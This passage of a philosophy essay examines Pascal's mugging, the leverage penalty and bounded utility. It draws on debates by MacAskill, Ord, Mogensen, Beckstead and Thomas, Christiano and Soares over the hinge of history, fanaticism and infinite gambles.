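| 10^110 | 7 × 10^−114 | Gamble | Practically the same as the first life's |

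A B of 10^100 seems at first to give Mennen everything he wants. You refuse a mugger whose story takes a thousand bits to describe, you turn down the gamble, and you still care about practically every life the visible universe could hold.

However, it is hard to keep a limit that high if you expect the torn sky to persuade you, because the offer then can't have a negligible probability today. Mennen's figures put that probability at about 10^−15. At that probability, refusing requires a B below about 700 billion, only about seven times the number of people born so far. To refuse with a higher limit, you would have to assign the offer a much smaller probability, and you would then share some of the stubbornness that made the Muggle look foolish.

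A low limit has unattractive results. With B at 10^11, you would rather have a civilisation of 10^13 people for certain than one of 10^80 people with a one in 10^30 risk of extinction, because the smaller civilisation is already so close to the limit. Similarly, if there is a worst possible value, one more person's torture hardly matters in a world that already contains enough misery.

A commenter on another post gave a smaller example. One button cures 1,000,001 people of terminal cancer, and another cures 1,000,000 and gives you a dollar. An agent near its utility limit might take the dollar. Someone replied that you can squeeze an unbounded scale into a finite range without changing the order of outcomes, so an agent that preferred the extra cure before would still prefer it. That is correct if the scale already includes the dollar and both outcomes are certain. But if the limit applies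 only to other people's lives and the dollar keeps its full value, the agent will choose the dollar once enough people are well.

The mugger might also exploit your uncertainty about whether your values are bounded. A critic argued that he need only threaten enough people for the chance that your values are unbounded to dominate your decision. The answer is to average the value scales you think might be right, weighted by their probabilities, and to require that the average has a limit. That works if you first give every scale the same range, for instance from 0 to 1. But you are then choosing to limit the unbounded view's influence, and someone who finds that view plausible may ask what justifies that choice.

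Bounded utility also makes the value of a life depend on how many people exist in places you will never see. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe contains 10^11 happy lives or 10^13. With B at 10^11, saving one person in the smaller universe matters more than saving any number of people in the larger one, where everything still to be gained is worth less than 10^−30. You would therefore act as if you lived in the smaller universe unless the evidence for the larger one was nearly conclusive. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy lives, its value is already at the limit, so saving another life makes it no better.

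## 2019 to 2022: The same prior applied to the influence of people alive today

A limit on value would change how much vast influence is worth, but not how likely anyone is to have it. That likelihood also matters when there is no mugger. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". His reason was that the coming centuries are the most dangerous that humanity will face, and that if we get through them by acting wisely, our descendants may spread through the galaxy. If Parfit was right, people alive today have power over vastly more people than themselves, a position that the leverage penalty makes improbable.

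The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill used a prior of the same kind to argue against Parfit's claim in an online essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He later turned it into a book chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020). He was asking whether people who want to improve the far future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors to spend. At a real return of 5 percent, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so they should spend now only if today's opportunities are exceptional. MacAskill therefore measures a time's influence by how much good you could expect to do by spending a given sum directly, rather than investing it.

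MacAskill considers two reasons for thinking that our time is exceptional. One is that we can now destroy ourselves but have neither learned to prevent it nor spread to other planets. The other is that some technology, most likely artificial intelligence that surpasses us, will soon let somebody set civilisation's values permanently. He associates this second view with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so Yudkowsky, who formulated the leverage penalty, also holds one of the beliefs that it makes improbable.

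### A random draw from a long future

If civilisation lasts for n centuries, MacAskill's prior that this century is the most influential is 1/n. He derives this from the self-sampling assumption, which also gives you a prior of m/n of being among the m most influential of n people. If you live in Scotland, for example, your prior of being among its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million.

If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your prior of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million, and raising it to one in ten takes a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a likelihood ratio of about 3, under reasonable assumptions, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. The arguments that we live at the hinge of history are informal and mostly concern events that haven't happened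 yet. MacAskill finds it hard to see why they should count for much more than one good trial.

Yudkowsky thought that looking around the room was enough to overcome a prior of 10^−68. MacAskill can agree that what we see there shows we are early humans, but he doubts whether early humans have the power to decide what happens to everyone else.

MacAskill also explains why some improbable things are easier to believe than others. You believe the sequence you see when someone tosses coins or deals from a shuffled pack, however improbable that exact sequence was. But if the cards are in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. He calls a claim "fishy" if there is a reasonably plausible way for it to seem true when it isn't. The belief that we live at the hinge of history is fishy because poor reasoning could easily produce it. Present events are more vivid than those a thousand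 years away, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival feudal lords because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

The 2019 essay estimates how much apparent evidence that we live at the hinge of history should raise the prior. If we do live at the hinge, we would certainly see such evidence. If we don't, MacAskill guesses that there was still a one in a hundred chance of seeing it, since at least one of the last hundred centuries must have looked decisive to the people in it. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to only one in 1,000.

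The guess seems reasonable for prophets and conquerors, but we have some kinds of evidence that Li Si did not. MacAskill gives the example of economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast can therefore last for only a short part of a long history, and we live in that part. MacAskill thinks this is the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential, because decisive technologies are more likely to arrive when technology is changing quickly. In 2019 he put the probability that ours is the most influential time at between 0.1 and 1 percent, and said that the figures felt made up. He also noted that fast growth doesn't make this century more likely to be the most influential than the next few.

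### Ord's early-weighted prior

Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, replied in the comments that the conclusion depended mostly on the uniform prior, which was the wrong choice. Extinction and a permanent fixing of values can each happen only once, so each century is less likely than the one before to be when it happens, because it may already have happened.

Ord's model is Laplace's rule of succession. If you start with no idea how often something happens, and it hasn't happened in n periods, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability of a decisive event this century is about one in 2,000. Ord would rather measure history in lives than in years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the probability to about one in 20. (He slightly prefers a different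 starting assumption, which halves both figures.)

Suppose that civilisation will last for a million centuries and that its values become fixed in one of them. The table shows the probability under each prior that this happens in the present century, and how evidence can change that probability.

| Prior | Probability that it is this century | Likelihood ratio needed to reach one in ten | Probability after evidence of 100 to 1 |
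| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over all million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 110,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Uniform over the first 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord's, measured in centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 220 | 4.8 percent |
| Ord's, measured in lives | 1 in 20 | 2 | 84 percent |

Two people who agree completely about the strength of the evidence can therefore end up at one in 10,000 and at 84 percent.

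Part of this gap comes from what they count as evidence. Someone with the uniform prior can still update on the fact that we live in roughly the first 2,000 of the million centuries. If the decisive century was bound to be one of these, our being this early has a likelihood ratio of 500, which raises the probability that ours is the decisive century from one in a million to one in 2,000, Ord's figure. MacAskill agreed that early generations should get more weight, and didn't think it mattered much whether that weight was in the prior or came from an update.

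It does matter *how much* more weight they get. Carl Shulman, another commenter, gave two reasons why it should be a lot. First, a given sum is a larger share of the world's resources when the population is small, and a civilisation that spreads through space would have an astronomically larger population than ours. Second, if there is even a one in 1,000 chance each year that civilisation dies out or settles into a permanent state, it will almost certainly have done so within a million years, leaving later generations with little to decide. MacAskill called these powerful arguments that he should have included, but answered that a small population doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to use their influence. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and would have done better to leave money to us, and by the same reasoning we may do better to leave it to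 our descendants.

MacAskill had several objections to Ord's prior. One was that under Laplace's rule, the first person ever to live would have an even chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were to follow. Another was that the probabilities don't add up to one. If only three people ever live, their chances of being the most influential are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which total three quarters, though one of them has to be the most influential. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for properties like strength when the total population is known, only where an early event rules out later ones. This also answers the second objection, because a decisive event might never happen, and the missing quarter is the probability that it doesn't happen in those three people's lifetimes.

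A more damaging objection is that nothing decisive seems to have happened yet. Ord acknowledged that his prior, measured in centuries, gave humanity only one chance in 2,001 of getting this far without a decisive event. Suppose you start by giving equal credence to Ord's prior and to the view that decisive events have a one in a million chance per century. After 2,000 quiet centuries, the second view is about 2,000 times more credible than Ord's prior, and the probability of a decisive event this century falls to about one in 800,000. Measured in lives, the quiet past is only 20 periods long, and the same calculation gives a probability of about one in 480. Ord had suggested that giving his prior some weight would be enough to make the hinge of history fairly probable, but he accepted that an argument of this kind might weaken or remove the effect.

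### Futures in which nobody else is born

The essay's original figure of one in a million assumed a 0.01 percent chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. That makes its expected length at least a million centuries, and MacAskill divided one by that number. William Kiely, a commenter, pointed out that he should instead have calculated 1/n for each possible length of n centuries and then averaged the results.

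In one of Kiely's examples, there is a 10 percent chance that humanity dies out this century and a 90 percent chance that it lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. If it dies out now, no later century can be more influential than this one. The probability that this century is the most influential of those remaining is therefore

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 10.09 percent.

Dividing one by the expected length of about 900 centuries would give 0.11 percent.

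The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, makes the same correction to the chapter's figures. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, your prior probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least one in 77,000. MacAskill treated a trillion trillion future people as certain and put the prior at one in a million trillion, which is more than 10^13 times smaller.

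MacAskill accepted Kiely's arithmetic but said the short futures were beside the point. Nearly all of the 10.09 percent comes from the case where humanity dies out, and being the most influential of a few people matters much less than being the most influential of trillions. He therefore restricted his claim to long futures. This fits the leverage penalty, which doesn't make it improbable that you are important in a small world.

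The restriction has an odd result, though. Mogensen notes that if "we live at the hinge of history" means both that we are highly influential and that humanity will last, then anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction. Parfit, however, meant that our survival is in doubt. Kiely had similarly pointed out that if humanity fails at some challenge this century, the future will be small, even though the people who failed had the power to make it large.

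The best reply to MacAskill's restriction is that our descendants will exist only if we succeed, so a count of the people who actually exist makes our position rare if humanity survives and fairly common if it doesn't. This resembles the 2007 objection that the mugger's victims don't exist yet.

### Importance as evidence of extinction

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) had already argued from this asymmetry that if we are unusually important, humanity will probably die out soon. An agent's importance in the paper depends on how much difference the agent *could* be expected to make, so wasting the chance would not make us less important.

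Suppose 100 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out soon, and 100 trillion if it survives. In both cases, the important people are the 10 billion who live through the dangerous period. Under the self-sampling assumption, you had a 1 in 10 chance of being important if the future is short, and 1 in 10,000 if it is long. Learning that you are important therefore favours the short future by 1,000 to 1, which raises a 5 percent prior probability of early extinction to 98.1 percent.

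This is the doomsday argument with importance in place of birth order. The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels the original argument, but Mogensen thinks it can't also cancel this one. SIA first makes the long future 1,000 times more probable. You then notice that you are here now, in a spot that exactly one person occupies in either future. You were 1,000 times less likely to be that person among the long future's 100 trillion people, so the two factors cancel. Your birth order adds no further evidence, since being here now already implies that you were born early. But being here now doesn't imply that you are important, so Mogensen counts importance as further evidence.

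Whether it is further evidence depends on where you expected the important people to be. The table gives the odds of a long future versus a short one at each step.

| What you have taken into account | If the important people could live at any time | If they live early in both futures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary evidence about extinction | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| The larger population, under SIA | 19,000 to 1 | 19,000 to 1 |
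| You are here, now | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| You are important | 0.019 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

Mogensen is right if important people could turn up anywhere among the 100 trillion, because it would then be surprising to find them this early in a long future. But his example places them among the first 100 billion people in both futures. One in ten of those early people is then important in either future, so learning that you are one of the important ones tells you nothing more about which future you are in, and SIA cancels the whole shift. The argument survives SIA only if you didn't already expect influence to come early, which is also the point on which MacAskill and Ord disagree.

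Someone who accepts the argument can also avoid the gloomy conclusion by doubting that we are important. Mogensen considers whether the danger might never pass, which would make our situation ordinary. That is about as gloomy, since a constant risk of 15 percent per century gives humanity less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years. He leans instead towards thinking that we have almost no effect on the risk, and may be as powerless as a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid arrive. The physicist in *Pascal's Muggle* rejected a well-supported theory because it gave him too much influence. Mogensen's reader can accept the physics and still believe in a long future, but only by concluding that we have little influence over it.

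### Evidence that could be enough

One commenter on MacAskill's essay inferred that even people who really did live at the hinge of history shouldn't believe it. That sounds like the Muggle who still refuses to believe after seeing the sky torn open, but MacAskill replied that he could imagine evidence that would make him highly confident. The arithmetic supports his reply, because a likelihood ratio of 10 million is only 23 bits of evidence, and even with a trillion trillion people to come, 57 bits would raise the probability to one in ten.

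It is hard to find 23 bits of evidence that you can trust. Recorded history covers too few centuries to show that people wrongly think their own era is decisive much less than 1% of the time. So a track record alone can't justify a likelihood ratio far above 100, however persuasive the arguments seem. Evidence about a well-understood physical mechanism can justify a much higher ratio.

MacAskill puts the natural risk of a collision with an asteroid large enough to end human life at about one in 100 million per year, but if several observatories independently tracked one towards Earth, their measurements could overcome that prior within days. Suppose ten people can deflect it, and their engineers expect the mission to succeed 95 percent of the time. With Mogensen's population figures, the self-sampling assumption favours failure by 1,000 to 1, so the crew should put their chance of success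 at only 1.9 percent. That seems absurd, which is a good reason to distrust the assumption. But even a crew that accepted it could be 99.9 percent confident of success if tests brought the expected failure rate down to one in a million. No amount of testing would be enough if a googolplex of people would live after a successful mission.

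## 2021 to 2026: Whether any prior can rescue unbounded values

The leverage penalty sets the probability of having vast influence, but someone who thinks that value has no limit still needs an acceptable way to rank gambles given those probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of ranking them has some consequence that is very hard to accept.

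### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999^2, 1,000 years with probability 0.999^3, and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and its probability only 0.1 percent smaller, so each seems worth taking. After 693 trades, you have an even chance of 10^693 years. After 50,000, your chance of getting 10^50,000 years is less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

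Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- **Recklessness.** For any certain prize, however good, and any probability, however small, that probability of some larger finite prize is better.
- **Timidity.** In some cases, no increase in the prize makes up for a slight decrease in its probability, however strictly you define "slight".
- **Intransitivity.** A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

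The proof follows the devil's method. If a ranking isn't timid, you can always lower the probability slightly and more than make up for it with a larger prize. A finite number of such steps takes the probability from 1 down to any positive number you like. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain prize you started with, so the ranking is reckless. The argument doesn't assume that you multiply values by probabilities. If you do, being reckless is the same as having no upper limit on value. (Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism.)

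Timidity is hard to accept even when no tiny probabilities are involved. Suppose a timid theory holds that a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number. A machine will save 1,000 people if a raffle is won, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 people instead, but with a 1 percent chance of malfunctioning and saving only 999. That is surely an improvement. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such modifications, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 people and saves nobody if it malfunctions. The timid theory has to reject at least one of these modifications, even though each one saves ten times as many people if the machine works and only one fewer in the unlikely event that it malfunctions.

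Timidity does not rule out long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was wonderful too. If value has a limit and so much past happiness has brought the world close to it, helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It might then be better to help a few people on the slim chance that the historians are wrong and the past was terrible. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold also has an odd result. Even in the best version that Beckstead and Thomas can construct, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

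Recklessness leads to a gamble that is better than any of its own prizes. For a reckless person, there is a prize so large that a half chance of it beats some modest certain prize, another so large that a quarter chance of it beats the first for certain, and so on indefinitely. A gamble that gives the nth prize with probability 1/2^n is better than each of them, so a reckless person would trade whatever they won for another ticket to the same gamble. They must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to every finite reward. A civilisation that reasoned this way might spend nearly all its resources looking for infinite value, even as it became increasingly certain that none existed.

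If you are unsure which theory of value is right, even a little credence in an unbounded theory can make your own utility function unbounded. If you weigh the theories by expected utility and never prefer an option that they all consider worse, your utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs, and one unbounded function makes the whole sum unbounded. The earlier remedy of giving every theory the same range avoids this only by changing how the unbounded theory ranks gambles.

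### The dogmatic solution

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has defended a version of the leverage penalty as a loophole in this paradox. This version applies to effects of every kind and assigns a prior of zero to any influence over infinite value. Reckless gambles will rarely come up, because you won't believe the odds that would make them attractive. Critics call this dogmatic, and the contributor accepts that description.

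The devil's tickets show how much this helps. Suppose your penalty counts moments of experience, so your prior odds that the devil can deliver 10^n years are one in 10^n. He then gives you evidence of his powers with a likelihood ratio of 10^20. The table compares taking his word with applying the penalty.

| Ticket | Years promised | Expected years, taking his word | Chance that it pays, with the penalty | Expected years, with the penalty |
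| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10^20 | 9.8 × 10^19 | 49 percent | 4.9 × 10^19 |
| 23 | 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^22 | 0.1 percent | 9.8 × 10^19 |
| 693 | 10^693 | 5 × 10^692 | 5 × 10^−674 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10^49,978 | 1.9 × 10^−50,002 | About a week |

With the penalty, you stop at ticket 23 instead of trading all night. That is much better, but you have still traded an even chance of 10^20 years for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10^23 years.

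The contributor admits that some long shots remain, and doesn't mind those that resemble voting. In a close election among N voters, your vote has roughly a 1/N chance of deciding a result that affects about N people, and many people think that is a good reason to vote. The contributor also admits that strong evidence can overcome the prior. It should, but this brings back gambles that are harder to defend. Suppose well-tested physics shows that our descendants could either have a civilisation of 10^40 people for certain or take a one in 10^30 chance of 10^80 people. The penalty for influence over 10^80 lives is only a few hundred bits, so good evidence could overcome it. The gamble then has an expected value of 10^50 lives, and someone with unbounded, linear values should take it.

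The obvious complaint is that the prior is motivated reasoning, since it seems to exist only to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. The contributor answers that Occam's razor is no better justified. Its past success can't justify it, because expecting that success to continue already relies on it, and we adopt it because we couldn't learn anything otherwise. Someone replied that many other biases would also let us learn, so usefulness is a poor reason to prefer Occam's razor. Usefulness is also a poor reason to prefer a prior of 1/N, because 1/N^2 would stop the mugger as well. Counting how many people can hold power over the rest is a better defence of 1/N, but it depends on the disputed claim that you might have been any of them.

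The zero probability for infinite influence is harder to accept. Another reader imagined waking up in what looks like the biblical heaven and living there for thousands of years. Under this prior, you would still have to be certain that this life would end. The contributor said he would sooner conclude that he had gone mad, and added that a probability only describes how someone chooses between bets, not how strongly they believe something. On this view, giving the mugger's claim a tiny probability means preferring a prize if a fair coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row to the same prize if the mugger is honest. This is consistent, but it removes most of the prior's interest, because a probability that only describes your refusal to bet on the mugger can't also be your reason for refusing.

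Even a well-justified prior would not address the theorem, because Beckstead and Thomas stipulate the probabilities and ask which ticket is better. Someone who says that nobody could rationally believe in ticket 50,000 leaves open whether it would be better than God's single year *if* it worked as often as the devil claims. The contributor concedes this and therefore calls the prior a loophole, since it wouldn't help at all if God vouched for the devil's odds.

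### A gamble that is better than itself

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano found a shorter route to a contradiction in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). He doesn't assume that preferences are transitive, or that a utility function exists, but only that they meet three conditions:

- No gamble is both better and worse than another.
- There is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, so that you would give up any prize for a coin toss between nothing and the next.
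- If you replace every part of a gamble with something better, the whole gamble gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts. Christiano calls this dominance.

Suppose you value lives linearly and are offered a gamble that saves no lives with probability 1/2, one life with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on, with the number of lives tripling and the probability halving at each step. We then replace each outcome with a coin toss that you prefer to it.

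| Outcome | Probability | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1/2 | Nothing or 1 life |
| 1 life | 1/4 | Nothing or 3 lives |
| 3 lives | 1/8 | Nothing or 9 lives |
| 9 lives | 1/16 | Nothing or 27 lives |

The new gamble is better than the old one by dominance. But half of each row's probability now leads to nothing, for a total of 1/2. The probability of one life is half of the first row's, or 1/4, that of three lives is half of the second row's, or 1/8, and so on. These are the same probabilities and outcomes as in the old gamble, so dominance implies that the gamble is better than itself.

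The problem is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, as in the mugging. Suppose a gamble saves 1 life with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/4, saves 9 with probability 1/8, loses 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. The contributions to its expected value are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69, 2.53 and so on. If you pair them from the start, every pair has a negative sum, so the gamble is worse than nothing. If you set the first one aside and pair the rest, every pair has a positive sum, so the gamble is better than nothing. The contradiction now needs only a weaker form of dominance, the principle that a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing is itself worse than nothing, and that a mixture of gambles that are all better than nothing is itself better than nothing.

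Christiano thinks unbounded utility is the easiest thing to give up, though he grants that people can't simply decide to have different preferences. He finds it less appealing to refuse to compare gambles with infinite expectations, because then you wouldn't care about doubling the probability of every good outcome. For someone determined to keep unbounded utility, he recommends the drastic step of no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty and finding some other basis for decisions.

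Others would keep both probability and unbounded utility but restrict which gambles are allowed. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who commented on the post, thinks unbounded utilities are basically fine if very good and very bad events are improbable enough for expected values to stay finite. You can still mix any finite number of such gambles, but not every infinite collection, so the paradoxical gambles never arise. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) supports this approach mathematically by extending the standard derivations of expected utility to unbounded functions, covering any distribution with a finite mean. The leverage and complexity penalties together would supply the kind of prior Garrabrant needs.

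*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives infinite gambles definite values by using a number system with infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a 50% chance of an infinitely valuable gamble is worth half as much as the gamble. The paper objects that bounded utility makes us change our values even in finite cases. Its number system removes the indifference that bothered Christiano, but his proof doesn't use numbers, so any such scheme must still break one of his conditions. The system makes reckless gambles easier to value but doesn't prevent recklessness, because any positive probability p of an infinite reward is worth p times an infinite number, which is more than any finite prize.

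In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes from Beckstead and Thomas's paradox that we can put formal decision theory aside if it gives bad results when values are huge. People managed without it for most of history. This is sensible advice for anyone who meets the mugger, but it doesn't help someone who has to specify how a machine should choose, which was Yudkowsky's original worry.

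### Large influence and large universes

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected that Christiano had tacitly assumed that any infinite mixture of gambles is itself a gamble you could face. You could deny this, perhaps with "some sort of 'leverage penalty'" that makes extremely valuable outcomes extremely improbable. Soares granted that a simplicity prior doesn't include such a penalty, and he wasn't sure how to formulate one or whether it was a good idea.

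Christiano replied that the penalty concerns the effects of one person's decision, while his results concern the value of whole universes. It may well be improbable that a given person's decision affects 3↑↑↑3 people. But if a universe can contain one person whose choice settles the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others, it can also contain 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations who all make similar choices and eat 3↑↑↑3 sandwiches, and the stakes are just as large even though nobody has unusual power.

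Suppose there are almost certainly ten billion people, but there is a one in a trillion chance that there are 10^100. Each person can do a neighbour a favour worth a thousandth of a life, and they will all make the same choice. The small universe adds about 10^7 lives to the expected value of everyone doing the favour, and the large one adds 10^85. The leverage penalty doesn't reduce the second figure, because each person affects only one neighbour. If you count only what your own choice causes, the large universe no longer dominates this decision. But you still need a view on how much better it would be for the large universe to exist, and the penalty doesn't help you form one.

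Soares agreed about the sandwiches but still questioned how anyone would come to believe in such stakes. He distinguished cosmically large numbers, such as 10^100, from mathematically large ones, such as 3↑↑↑3. The second kind didn't dominate his decisions because he would want a convincing account of how the universe got so large and how he came to be the person on whom it all depended. His reason didn't seem to be that he was sure no universe was that big, or that value runs out at the cosmic scale. He would worry about 3↑↑↑3 people once he had the same kind of reason to think they depended on him as we now have for about 10^50 future people.

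Christiano pointed out that this isn't a leverage penalty, because the reasoning that leads us to believe in 10^50 future people could equally lead us to believe in 3↑↑↑3. Soares agreed, and said he had no enthusiasm for "artificial" penalties that simply divide by 3↑↑↑3. He had meant, more broadly, that an agent that reasoned properly about being a small part of the world it is thinking about might find huge gambles less probable than one would expect from their short descriptions.

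Christiano's strongest argument is that we already face a gamble with no finite expected value. A universe of 3↑↑↑3 people seems to him perhaps 2^1000 times less likely than ours, and nobody seriously argues that we should be certain the world isn't enormous. In his more ordinary examples, there might be a 5 percent chance that a civilisation could run its computers on almost no energy and so support more than 10^100 times as many lives as we would otherwise expect, and a 20 percent chance that space is already far vaster than that. Whichever possibility you consider last seems to outweigh the others, just as rearranging the infinite gamble makes it better than itself. He had given up on unbounded utility because he couldn't get consistent answers to practical questions, such as how valuable faster technological progress would be.

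Soares said that this moved him a little and was the crux, but he wasn't convinced. He was happy to use probabilities for whether a shop has milk, but less happy to use them for which mathematical universe is real. He also noticed that the infinities in physics keep turning out to be inaccessible. Space may go on forever, for example, but we can reach only a finite part of it. One of his guesses was that nothing real can face an unlimited gamble. His others were that utility functions work only on a local scale, that infinite collections don't make sense, and that utility is bounded. He considered the last a serious candidate, but did not want to settle on it while he was still confused.

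Christiano used an analogy to answer the suggestion that unlimited gambles never occur. Suppose you feel sure that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, and then learn that B can never happen. Your preferences will no longer cause you trouble, but you have still learned that your intuitions aren't tracking anything consistent. Soares mostly agreed. He expects that if unbounded utility is right, someone will explain why an infinite gamble is a confused idea and not merely an impossible one.

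Christiano thinks a universe of 10^30 people might matter twice as much as one of 10^20, or barely more, but not ten billion times as much. When the question *is* about influence, he suggested counting the losses of everyone who wrongly believes they have it, much as Mennen's readers had counted the cost of paying frauds. This method needs no special prior, but it too compares options within a universe of a given size, so it can't be used to decide how much the size should matter.

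### Bets that cannot lose until you take them all

The philosopher Vann McGee showed in 1999 that someone with unbounded utility can also lose for certain by accepting a series of favourable bets, known as a Dutch book. Yudkowsky restated the argument in *Trust in Bayes* and stressed that it only assumes there is always a better outcome. Utility doesn't have to be linear in anything, and no outcome has to be infinitely good.

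In one version, a casino tosses a coin until it first lands tails and settles each bet according to which toss that is. The table gives the results in units of utility.

| Bet | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | 1 |
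| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | 1 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The fifth bet pays 192 if the first tails comes on the fifth toss, and the series continues this way. Each bet has an expected value of one unit, so you should accept every one. But the next bet's losses cancel each bet's winnings, so if you take them all, you lose exactly one unit if the coin ever lands tails.

If you stop after five bets, you have a one in 32 chance of winning 191 units and otherwise lose one. The gamble has a positive expected value, and each further bet raises that value while lowering the chance of winning. You are certain to lose only if the number of bets is infinite. As a commenter on *Trust in Bayes* explained, the expected value of the whole set then differs from the sum of the bets' expected values. A limit on utility prevents this, because the casino needs ever larger prizes to keep the bets attractive.

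In October 2025, *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post on LessWrong, used McGee's result to argue for bounded utility. The post concedes that nobody has time to make infinitely many bets, an objection McGee had answered by saying it would be surprising if we were rational only because our choices are finite in number. His answer has some force, but infinite sums misbehave in ordinary arithmetic too. One reader compared the bets to −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to be infinitely large or infinitely negative depending on how you group the terms, yet nobody concludes from this that there must be a largest integer. The post relies more on introspection: when you imagine improving a utopia, each change seems to add less than the one before. Someone who values only paperclips would not notice this decline, since there is always room for another paperclip.

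Another reader proposed keeping utility unbounded and changing the prior. Suppose each planet is worth one unit and the probability that the universe has exactly n planets is 1/2^n. Utility has no limit, but its expected value is only two units, and a casino that promises 80 planets almost certainly doesn't have them. The reply was that this requires a very strange prior that penalises large things, and that the original *Pascal's Mugging* had already settled the case against such priors. That is a fair objection to this example, because its prior makes you practically certain that the universe is small before you make any observations.

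The leverage penalty can stop you from accepting all of McGee's bets without that consequence, because it makes it improbable that you have vast influence without making a vast universe improbable. Suppose the stakes are lives that depend on your bets. Once the stakes exceed what your evidence supports, the chance that the casino controls n lives falls as 1/n, so these stakes all have the same expected size, whether you would win or lose them. From the second bet onwards, each bet is twice as likely to lose as to win. You would therefore accept the early bets and decline the later ones. If you knew that the casino could honour bets of any size, you would accept them all.
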